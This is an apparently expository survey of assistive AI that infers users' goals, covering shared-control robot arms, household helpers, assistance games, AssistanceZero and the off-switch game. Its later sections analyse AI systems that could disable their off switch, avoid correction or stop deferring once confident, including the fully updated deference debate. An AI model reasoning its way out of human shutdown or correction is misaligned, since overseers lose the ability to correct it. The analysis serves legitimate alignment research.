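| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| Person sets γ | 86.8% | 4.50 s |
| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

DQN learns to assist by trial and error without computing goal probabilities. IDA intervenes only when it estimates that the expert's action is better than the person's. Neither infers a probability distribution over goals and then commits to the most likely one, so BRACE's better results don't show how much committing reduces performance.

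The remaining main tests used simulated users. In one, a simulated arm had to reach targets despite a noisy pilot. According to the paper, this does not test uncertainty about goals. In another, an arm had to place a cube in one of three similar bins. BRACE succeeded in 86% of trials, DQN in 74% and IDA in 68%.

Two further comparisons are more relevant to the question. The first replaced the posterior with equal probabilities for every goal, which reduced success by 7.4% and raised the average time from 3.12 to 3.96 seconds. But this version couldn't use what it had learned from the person's movements, whereas an assistant that commits to the most likely goal still does.

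The second comparison used a maze with 15 possible goals. The paper reports that BRACE improved success over "MAP-based" approaches by 1.1% when uncertainty was low, 4.3% when it was high, and 13.1% when there were multiple targets. The appendix describes the MAP baseline as a version that still passes its probabilities to the controller, but whose inference module is frozen while the controller trains. If so, the comparison measures the benefit of training the two parts together, even though the gains also follow the pattern one would expect if committing to one goal were the problem. The benefit of joint training can be large, since in another test a version with a frozen inference module succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the best jointly trained one.

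### What BRACE's theorems show

Under the first theorem, the best level of assistance falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and increases as obstacles become more severe. The proof assumes that extra assistance brings a larger gain for the true goal than on average over all the goals. This assumption is reasonable when the expert's movement suits only one goal. It fails for turning the fork, which helps equally with every bite, so uncertainty is no reason to reduce assistance there.

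The second theorem is about the cost of committing. Let γ_g be the best level of assistance for goal g, and γ\* the best level for the whole posterior. U_g(γ) is the payoff of level γ when the goal is g, and U_g″ is its second derivative, which measures how sharply the payoff curves. The theorem is supposed to give the extra loss from committing to the most likely goal. The printed formula is:

Average of [U_g(γ_g) − U_g(γ\*)] = ½ × average of [|U_g″| × (γ_g − γ\*)²]

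The averages are over the posterior. The left side compares γ\* with the level an assistant would choose if it knew the goal, so the formula measures the Bayesian regret of an assistant that already weighs every goal. The level that suits the most likely goal doesn't appear as such in the formula.

For example, suppose the payoff under each goal is −(γ − γ_g)², the negative squared distance between the chosen level γ and that goal's best level γ_g. One goal has a probability of 0.6 and a best level of 0.8, and the other has a probability of 0.4 and a best level of 0.3. The level that maximizes the expected payoff under the posterior is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, while committing to the most likely goal gives 0.8.

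| Comparison | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Weighing the goals, compared with knowing the goal | 0.06 |
| Committing, compared with knowing the goal | 0.10 |
| Committing, compared with weighing the goals | 0.04 |

The printed formula gives a gap of 0.06, while a different formula in the appendix gives 0.10, which is the whole loss from committing. The actual gap is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04.

So the theorem's general conclusion that the loss from committing grows with the square of the distance between the two levels still holds, at least for payoffs like these. But the printed formula can give a positive loss when there is none. This happens when the most likely goal's best level equals γ\* and the other goals have different best levels.

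### Household help from twenty guesses

Steering is a simple kind of help because movements can be added together, but a helper fetching plates can't put one halfway between two tables. In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a helper for simulated apartments where someone sets a table, fills a dishwasher or fridge, prepares a meal or gets snacks. The tasks cover 661 distinct goals, each specifying which objects should end up where.

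A neural network, trained on 6,000 episodes of a simulated person working alone, proposes 20 goals based on what has changed so far. For each goal, a planner predicts the person's next steps. The helper discards a proposal when the person does something outside the predicted plan, and it draws 20 new ones when none are left or after 15 steps.

The helper then looks for a useful subgoal, such as getting a plate to a particular place. Apart from a term that discourages it from disturbing the apartment unnecessarily, the value of a subgoal is:

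Value = (share of proposals that need it) × (steps saved for the person) − (steps the helper must take)

Suppose the plate goes on the kitchen table in 60% of the proposals and on the coffee table in 40%. Taking it to the kitchen table would take the person 30 steps and the helper 10, so the value of the helper doing it is 0.6 × (30 − 10) − 10 = 2. The person holds the plate at some point in every proposal, so handing it over is useful with probability 1. If fetching it would take the person 22 steps and the helper 8, the handover has a value of 1 × (22 − 8) − 8 = 6. The helper therefore hands over the plate and lets the person choose the table. Puig and colleagues observed this kind of handover, and also saw the helper return a spare fork to its place after inferring that the person needed no more.

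In 100 test episodes, NOPA sped up the tasks more than any of the baselines, not counting a helper that knew the true goal. One baseline acts on the network's most probable goal, which it updates at every step. This tests committing better than the feeding study does, because the baseline doesn't wait for a confidence threshold. NOPA's lead over it grew when the network had only 300 training episodes and so made worse guesses. Puig and colleagues attribute the lead to using several goal proposals.

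That explanation is plausible, but the baseline also lacks NOPA's check against the person's actions and its method for valuing subgoals. Removing the check alone made NOPA significantly worse. Another baseline kept the check and several proposed goals, planned for each goal, and took the most common first action. NOPA beat this baseline too, so some of its advantage comes from how it chooses help when there are several possible goals. A cleaner test would keep NOPA's full inference and planner but plan for only the most likely goal.

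In most episodes, a planning program simulated the person. Puig and colleagues also ran 40 trials with ten human participants, who worked either alone or with one of three helpers. NOPA again did best, followed by the helper that used the most probable goal and then the one that used a randomly chosen goal.

### Adding an instruction

People often tell an assistant only part of what they want. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that infers a person's goal from both their actions and such instructions. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for themselves and the assistant, and mentions a few of its steps. If someone walking towards a locked door asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys, they probably mean the one they need for their plan.

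For each possible goal, CLIPS computes a joint plan and derives the commands the person might give. A language model then estimates how likely the person would be to express each command in the words they actually used. CLIPS uses Bayes' rule to combine this with the likelihood of the person's actions, which gives a posterior over goals. It chooses how to help by minimising the expected cost over this posterior, using the same shortcut as hindsight optimisation.

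Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with four coloured gems behind locked doors, and on 25 household problems with 6 to 12 possible tasks. A simulated person carried out the plans. In the table, plan lengths are relative to CLIPS, so a higher number means reaching the goal took longer.

| Evidence used | Gems: probability of the true goal | Gems: plan length | Household: probability of the true goal | Household: plan length |
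|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and instruction (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

All three versions in the table weigh the goals, so the differences between them show the value of better evidence. Other baselines followed the instruction literally, without inferring a goal, and their plans were about one and a half times as long. None of the baselines inferred a posterior and then committed to the most likely goal.

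Some individual puzzles are more informative. In one, the person asks the assistant to unlock the red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem. An assistant that had settled on a single gem would have no reason to prefer a door because it also led to the other.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked 100 people how the assistant should help in the gem puzzles. The participants' average answers correlated with CLIPS's choices at 0.96, and both the participants and CLIPS chose sensible help in puzzles where the goal remained uncertain.

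### The conditions these tests share

The lists of goals were mostly short and included the true goal. The arm experiments had three possible objects or three possible bites, and the gem puzzles had four gems. NOPA's 661 goals all came from five templates that its network had trained on. Averaging over the goals is easy under these conditions.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that does not rely on a fixed list of goals. As a person steers the arm with a joystick, a language model keeps proposing new goals, such as "clean the plate" after the arm picks up a sponge. The system updates each goal's weight from the joystick inputs, but the robot helps only with the most likely goal, or returns full control to the person if none fits. In a study with 12 people, participants spent less time steering than with earlier methods. The system therefore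 keeps a distribution for inference but commits to one goal when it acts. The study does not show whether weighing all the goals when acting would have helped more.

Most of the tests also gave the program a steady stream of input. A person holding a joystick provides the next clue within a fraction of a second, so assuming that uncertainty is about to disappear does little harm. The CLIPS experiments were an exception. They fixed the posterior once the person had given the instructions, so the assistant had to act despite any remaining uncertainty. A desktop assistant would be in a similar position if the user searched for a receipt and then left the computer.

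Finally, most mistakes were easy to reverse. If the arm drifts towards the wrong cup, the person can push it back, and NOPA's helper can return a fork. When a mistake takes only a second or two to correct, an assistant loses little by committing to one goal or by acting early. It could lose more when its help includes submitting an expense claim. The feeding results are therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant should act at once when its first action is hard to undo.

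## Waiting, asking and deferring

An assistant about to do something hard to undo can first try to learn more about the user's goal. It might wait for the user's next action, ask a question, or propose an action that the user can refuse. To decide whether any of these is worthwhile, it needs the probability of each goal, because the objective averaged over the goals is no longer enough.

### What a question is worth

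After the receipt search, the desktop assistant's best option was to collect the receipts, for an expected payoff of about 5.3. If it knew the goal, it could expect 7.8. The difference of about 2.5 is the value of information, which is how much better the assistant expects to do by learning something before it acts. If the payoffs are minutes of the user's time, a question that reveals the goal is worth asking when it takes the user less than about two and a half minutes.

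"Is this for an expense claim?" is worth the full 2.5, because the assistant can submit after a yes and collect after a no. "Are you planning a trip?" is worth nothing, because the answer would reduce the assistant's uncertainty without improving what it does. After a no, the odds of a claim against a dispute are still 5 to 2, so collecting is still best, and after a yes there is nothing to gain.

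Waiting can supply the same kind of information. Suppose a user with a claim opens the expense form next with probability 0.9, and any other user does so with probability 0.1. An assistant that waits, then submits if the user opens the form and otherwise collects the receipts, has an expected payoff of about 6.9. Waiting therefore adds about 1.6, minus the loss from the delay. But if the user's next choice is again between the receipt search and the calendar, waiting for it adds nothing, because the assistant should collect the receipts whichever one the user chooses.

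The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected payoff. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, states the result as an inequality:

Sum over answers e of P(e) × (best expected payoff after e) ≥ best expected payoff now

To see why, suppose the assistant ignores the answer and does what it would have done anyway. Averaged over the possible answers, that action has the same expected payoff as before. Choosing the best action after each answer does at least as well. The proof assumes that asking carries no penalty and doesn't change the options or their payoffs. It also assumes the assistant is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

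An assistant that treats the claim as certain expects a payoff of 10 with or without an answer, so it values every question at zero. An assistant that keeps only the average objective can calculate that submitting is worth 0.7 and collecting 5.3, but it can't calculate the 7.8, which depends on how each action's payoff varies from goal to goal. Keeping the distribution isn't always enough. An assistant using hindsight optimisation keeps it but never seeks information, because the method assumes the goal is about to become clear anyway.

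### Requirements the user didn't mention

Even a user who states a goal may leave out something that seemed too obvious to say. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre, which they want to see. Because of roadworks, the assistant plans a metro journey that reaches the museum but misses the sights.

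Tulli and colleagues look for bottlenecks, states that every route to the goal must pass through. The tourist believes every route passes through the river and the centre, so sees no need to mention them. The assistant lists the bottlenecks in each way the user might picture the task and treats them all as possible subgoals. It plans to satisfy as many as it can and asks about the rest. It stops when it has a plan guaranteed to include every subgoal the user wants, or when it knows that no such plan exists.

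To ask the fewest questions on average, the assistant should start with the subgoals it can't achieve. Suppose a tourist might want any combination of three things, which are to cross an old bridge, pass the cathedral and pass the market. The bridge is closed, and no available route passes both the cathedral and the market. Each wish has a probability of one half, independently of the others. If the assistant asks about the bridge first and the tourist says yes, it can stop asking, because no route will do. It asks 1.75 questions on average this way, compared with 2.25 if it starts with the cathedral. It will usually have to ask about the bridge eventually, because until it does, it can't know whether any route will satisfy the tourist.

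The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and always recognise what they want. The method also aims for a guarantee rather than the highest expected payoff, so it might ask about a subgoal that the user almost certainly doesn't care about. An assistant that weighed how much a question would disrupt the user would risk not asking.

### When the goal will arrive later

Sometimes the assistant can't ask and has to do something useful while it waits to learn the goal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models a situation in which the assistant learns nothing about the objective until the user eventually reveals all of it. A driver waiting for a booking is in this position, and may do well to wait within easy reach of many likely customers.

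Suppose the user reveals the objective with probability p at each step. Turner and colleagues prove that until this happens, the assistant should act as though each state s had the following reward, with later steps counting for less:

Reward of s = (1 − p) × average objective at s + p × average over goals of the best achievable value from s

The first term is the payoff from being in that state while the objective is unknown. The second rewards the assistant for keeping its options open. If the assistant will never learn the objective, p is zero and only the average objective remains, which agrees with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem.

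For example, suppose the assistant has to store the receipts in the company's expense system or an ordinary folder. The average objective gives the expense system 1 per step and the folder 0. When the goal becomes known, the assistant can expect 7.8 if the receipts are in the folder but only 5 if they are in the expense system, because the user can't retrieve them from there for a dispute. At p = 0.1, the expense system scores 1.4 and the folder about 0.8. At p = 0.5, the scores are 3 and 3.9. The folder is better when p is above about 0.26. An assistant committed to the claim would have no reason to prefer the folder at any p.

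This problem is much easier to solve than most problems of planning under uncertainty, because it reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process with a modified reward. But the simplification depends on the user's message always arriving. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment, an assistant that values its own options might protect them by preventing people from correcting it.

### Assistance games

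The blog post *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a plan for AI alignment that researchers once discussed, and calls it very naive. They would apply inverse reinforcement learning to a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function representing human values, and then train an AI to maximise that function. The AI would have no reason to ask anything while acting, because the learning would already be finished.

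An assistance game puts learning and acting into one problem. It is a model in which a person and an assistant share one payoff function that only the person knows. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as follows. At the start, the environment draws a goal g and an initial state from a known distribution. At each step both players act, both receive the same reward, and the state changes. The person's choices can depend on g, but the assistant's can depend only on what has happened so far. Together they try to maximise:

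Expected total = E[the sum over t of δᵗ⁻¹ × R(state, person's action, assistant's action; g)]

Here δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The reward starts accumulating at the first step, so helping, waiting and asking can be compared by the total reward each leads to. Asking a question lowers the immediate reward, but is worthwhile if it improves later actions enough to raise the total. Fern and colleagues studied an early version of this model, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the version known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016.

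*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) summarises the case that Rohin Shah and others made in 2020 for preferring assistance games to learning a reward first. In an assistance game, a single policy handles both learning and control, so useful behaviour such as teaching and active learning can emerge without the designer adding it. The disadvantage is that finding the best assistant is generally intractable. Even if the person's behaviour is fixed and known, it requires solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a sequential decision problem with hidden information.

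### What passive observation gives up

An assistant that only observes can't ask questions, and it assumes that the user isn't trying to tell it anything. Hadfield-Menell (2021) emphasises in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that the person in an assistance game has an incentive to teach the assistant, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out.

Suppose desktop users always take the best first action for their goal. Users with a claim or a dispute search for the receipt, and users planning a trip open the calendar. Under the original prior (0.5 for a claim, 0.3 for a trip and 0.2 for a dispute), an assistant that collects the receipts after a search earns 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 on average. Now suppose users and the assistant share a convention that anyone with a dispute opens the calendar first. The assistant can then submit after a search and collect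 after the calendar, which earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.2 on average. Users with a dispute lose 2 by not searching straight away, which lowers the average by 0.4 to 5.8, still above the 4.2 earned without the convention.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses this effect with building blocks. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two left to place. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places a block at the side, and the robot has to place the last one.

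A robot that assumes the person is working alone reasons that builders of shape A always place the block at the side, while builders of shape B do so half the time. If b was the probability of shape A beforehand, it is now:

P(A | side) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

With b = 0.25 this gives 0.4, so the robot completes shape B. Placing the block on top would also have led to shape B. A person who wants shape A therefore cannot get it when b is below one third, and assuming a higher β doesn't help. The receipt search had a similar limit, since no value of β could raise the probability of the claim above 5/7.

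Lazarski and Fernández Fisac overcome this limit by adding two levels of reasoning. A person who understands the robot and wants shape B will place the block on top, because a side block might suggest shape A. A robot that expects this will take a side block to mean shape A, and will build the right shape either way. They prove that for one class of assistance games, this single round of reasoning about each other gives the best possible joint strategy. The robot also learns the goal in one step, so it doesn't need the intractable planning.

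The gain depends on people teaching. If shape A has a probability of 0.25 and people who want shape B still choose the side half the time, the robot that expects teaching builds the right shape 62.5% of the time. The simpler robot always builds shape B, so it is right 75% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that responds strongly to people's actions gives them more control even if its model of teaching is wrong. This is true for someone who knows how the robot will respond, but not for someone who places blocks without thinking about it. Hadfield-Menell similarly found that strategies based on communication can reach the best possible performance, but can do arbitrarily badly if the person and the robot use different codes.

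People and assistants would therefore need some way to arrive at a shared code. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play the same short game many times. In each round the person sees the current goal and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. The benchmark is the fixed pair of policies that would have done best in hindsight, one mapping goals to the person's actions and the other mapping those actions to the assistant's.

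Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the benchmark's. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that level grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two players start with a shared way of translating sequences of actions into policies, the total shortfall grows only roughly as √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share of the benchmark unless RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve a huge class of problems thought to be hard.

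The goal can change from round to round, which suits momentary objectives, but the sequence of goals must be fixed in advance. This assumption excludes the kind of influence that Carroll and colleagues worry about. The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm that repeatedly recomputes policies for both players, which office workers won't do. So the result shows that learning a convention is computationally feasible, but not that ordinary users would learn one.

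### AssistanceZero and the unfinished house

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, often with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in an environment based on Minecraft, where a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The grid measures 11 × 10 × 10, and each location can hold one of ten block types, counting air. The person and the assistant share a reward, gaining 1 for each correct change to a block and losing 1 for each incorrect one.

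At this scale, even the most likely complete house may have a tiny probability, so it is not much use. But many candidate houses share a foundation or a wall. Placing a block that is correct with probability p has an expected immediate reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one half. An assistant can therefore act sensibly using the probability of each block type at each location, without listing the houses.

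Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It has to learn both to predict the goal and to act on its predictions from the same noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant places are wrong, so it learns to place almost none. The best version built 7% of the house. A simulated person needed 191 actions with its help, compared with 200 alone.

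AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the Go and chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network outputs a choice of action, an estimate of future reward, the probability of each block type at each location, and a prediction of the person's next action. The search uses the last two to simulate what might happen next. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation while helping.

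Training also requires a realistic simulated person. Simulated people that only maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. The best model combined planning with imitation of five human players, recorded over 18 sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues used this model to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like current language models. One learned to predict a builder's actions and acted only when it was confident. The other was trained further on recordings of an expert helper. Real people then built houses with some of the assistants and rated their helpfulness on a five-point scale.

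| Assistant | Simulated person's actions | Share of house built by assistant | Rating by real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2% | – |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

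The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping a distribution, because the other two assistants differed in how they learned and neither explicitly predicted the house. Comparing AssistanceZero with a version that treated its most likely block at every location as certain would have been a more direct test. The results do remove one objection to keeping the distribution, that there are too many goals to reason about. The game has no action for asking questions in words, so the assistant can learn only from what the person builds and breaks. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models on assistance games played through conversation, where an assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions.

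### Letting the user refuse

An assistant can also learn about the goal by proposing an action and waiting for approval. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed this as a game between a person and a robot with an off switch. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. The action is worth U to the person, and doing nothing is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot doesn't.

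Acting immediately has an expected value of E[U], and switching off has a value of 0, so the best the robot can do alone is max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a rational person lets it proceed when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. The result is then U or 0, whichever is larger, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than either E[U] or 0. Therefore:

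E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the desktop example, submitting the claim has an expected payoff of 0.7. If the user can veto it, only users with a claim will let it through, and the expected payoff rises to 0.63 × 10 ≈ 6.3, which is higher than the 5.3 for collecting the receipts. If the assistant collects the receipts after a veto, it gets the full value of knowing the goal.

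| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Submit without asking | 0.7 |
| Collect without asking | 5.3 |
| Propose submitting, and do nothing if refused | 6.3 |
| Propose submitting, and collect if refused | 7.8 |

The benefit of waiting shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. Neth discusses an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so Rob should ask only if doing so inconveniences Alice by less than 0.5.

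### When the veto loses its value

The argument needs a person who usually makes the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. For an assistant whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they give the gain from waiting as:

Gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

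π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly the decision depends on U. An override is any decision that goes against the assistant's own best guess. The first term is large when the assistant is unsure and the person's decisions track the value of the action. The second is what the assistant would lose if overrides happened at random.

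In the desktop example, suppose the user clicks the wrong button with probability ε, whatever the goal. Proposing to submit, with collecting as the fallback, is worth about 7.8 − 9.7ε. This beats collecting without asking as long as the user is wrong less than about 26% of the time. An assistant that is certain of the claim won't wait if the user ever makes a mistake, because submitting is worth 10 to it and waiting is worth less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the person is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

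Mishearing has the same effect as a mistaken answer. In the second hotel example, Rob does better to book without asking if he would mishear Alice's answer as its opposite more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth also questions whether an AI would always value information. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and agents that follow them sometimes prefer not to learn because the evidence might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent can't be certain that it will update correctly.

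The assistant may also know something that the user doesn't. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a user wants to delete some files, and only the user knows whether the computer runs an older or a newer operating system. The assistant has written code that works on one of them, and only the assistant knows which. The two systems are equally likely, as are the two kinds of code.

| | Code for the older system | Code for the newer system |
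|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the older system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the newer system | −1 | 5 |

Even a perfectly rational user is better off when the assistant sometimes doesn't ask. If the assistant always waits, a user on the older system should refuse, because the code would be worth −1 on average, and a user on the newer system should accept. The average value is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the older system without asking and waits only when it has code for the newer one.

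The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the user which code it has written. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the user without any loss. But partial remedies, such as giving the user more information or letting the assistant send a limited message, can make the best assistant defer less often.

A designer might try to guarantee deference by making the assistant less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to wait but makes the assistant less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. In their simulations, the assistant was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the true posterior.

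### When nothing remains to be learned

An assistant that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned everything it can. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a dispute between two research organisations, Eliezer Yudkowsky's MIRI and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI hoped that an AI uncertain about human preferences would let people switch it off. MIRI replied that the AI would do better to avoid being switched off, keep learning about people's preferences, and then act on what it has learned.

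An AI that defers to people only while it is uncertain about their goal is dangerous if it learns the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to consult people, but it has no doubts about the paperclips. Once someone tells it that the colour is red, it has no reason to consult people again.

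The desktop assistant could fail in the same way on a smaller scale. Suppose the user wants the receipt for a tax return, but the assistant's candidate goals don't include tax returns. The assistant reads the user's email and becomes certain that the goal is an expense claim. If the user then refuses the submission, the assistant can only interpret the refusal as a mistake. If it expects users to refuse by mistake 5% of the time, it values waiting for approval at 9.5 and submitting without asking at 10.

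Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the off switch being the only source of information about the objective. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide what to do. An assistant that can foresee learning the objective this way may have a reason to avoid being switched off long before it has finished learning.

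Defenders of assistance games can reply that an assistant with the correct objective doesn't need an off switch. If it has learned exactly what the user wants, it will refuse to stop only when stopping would be a mistake. On this view, the fault in the tax example is in the list of goals and how the assistant interprets evidence, not in its reasoning about deference. This seems right, but people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made that kind of error, and an assistant that defers only when its model is right doesn't protect them from it.

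In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten reports, Russell also argued that the objection undervalues the progress made by having an AI learn human values. He said that someone who writes down a correct algorithm for square roots, instead of guessing the square root of an enormous number, has made progress and not merely moved the problem elsewhere. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he replied that if the rule leads the AI to the wrong objective, having learned that objective from humans won't make the AI accept being shut down.

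A more practical reply is that the AI may take a very long time to run out of things to learn. Russell imagines it starting with a weak prior over human preferences and converging gradually. Until it converges, it can still learn from people's decisions. This gives less protection when the AI has other ways to learn, because an assistant that can learn the same things by reading email has less reason to wait for approval.

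This reply works better for momentary objectives than for lasting values. A user who filed a claim this morning may want to dispute a charge this afternoon, so the assistant becomes uncertain again with each new task. But it also keeps learning about the user's habits. After a year it might know that 99% of this user's receipt searches are for claims and the rest are for disputes. Submitting without asking would then be worth 9.7 minutes of the user's time, and letting the user veto would raise this to 9.9, a gain of about 12 seconds. If reading the prompt takes longer than that, the assistant should stop asking. A designer who still wants the user to approve every submission would have to make approval a fixed rule, because the assistant would no longer be uncertain enough to justify asking.

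## What watching cannot reveal, and what a wrong model does

The comparisons so far have mostly relied on the assistant's probabilities, which can fail in two ways. Sometimes several goals fit the user's behaviour equally well, so their relative probabilities depend on the prior however long the assistant watches. This uncertainty is real and lasting, which is a reason to keep the whole distribution. At other times the model behind the probabilities is wrong, and the assistant becomes confident in a goal the user doesn't have. An assistant that weighs every goal in this misleading distribution may do no better than one that commits to the most likely goal.

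### When the prior decides

Receipt searches leave the odds of a claim versus a dispute at 5 to 2 for any value of β, so if those odds are wrong, observing more receipt searches won't correct them.

How much an error in the prior matters depends on the payoffs. With the original payoffs, submitting is better only if the odds of a claim are above 6.5 to 1, so collecting is the wrong choice only if the true odds are at least 2.6 times what the prior implies. If the penalty for a wrong submission during a dispute is only 1, submitting and collecting are almost equally good, and a slightly different prior would reverse the choice.

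Watching perfectly rational users in enough different situations would resolve the ambiguity between goals like these. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching users doesn't resolve it when they also make mistakes.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. They assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation and so has nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, every reward function fits the behaviour, because some planner would turn it into exactly that behaviour.

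Someone who keeps searching for receipts may want to file a claim and be fairly good at pursuing that goal. They may want nothing and search out of habit. Or they may want above all to avoid filing a claim, but be so bad at avoiding it that they usually do the opposite. The softmax rule can't rule out this last possibility if β can be negative. With β at −1 and the search worth −2, the likelihood of a search is still 0.88, because it depends only on the product of β and the value.

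One might hope to reject the odd explanations because they are more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward function, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. A program that contains a planner and a reward function needs only a little more code to generate the behaviour. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
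2. Some odd explanations are almost that simple. One of them gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and adds a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias in detail. For instance, thinking about irrelevant numbers changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
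4. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes very little code. A person's reward function and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

The third step is a conjecture, and the others assume a programming language that can express basic operations briefly. But the fourth step is enough to leave an assistant with no reason to do anything. If the assistant gives equal probability to a reward function and its opposite, the two average to zero for every action.

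Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an "easy goal inference problem" in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thinks this problem is still wide open.

Even a perfect model of a person only allows an AI to imitate that person, so better predictions don't solve the problem. If a user opens a discontinued expense form every month, an AI that imitates the user perfectly will open it too. To do better, the AI has to know that opening the old form is a mistake. Christiano therefore calls the model of people's errors "the main affair".

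### Why everyday goals are easier

Both arguments concern inferring what someone wants from behaviour alone, with almost no assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer goals. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which goals are likely, and observation can't supply them. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must already share some such assumptions.

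For office work, the assumptions can be modest. If β is positive, users do better than chance at their own goals, which rules out the explanation that the user is trying to avoid filing a claim. A short list of ordinary goals rules out most of the other odd explanations. Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains where people are approximately rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He thinks it can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

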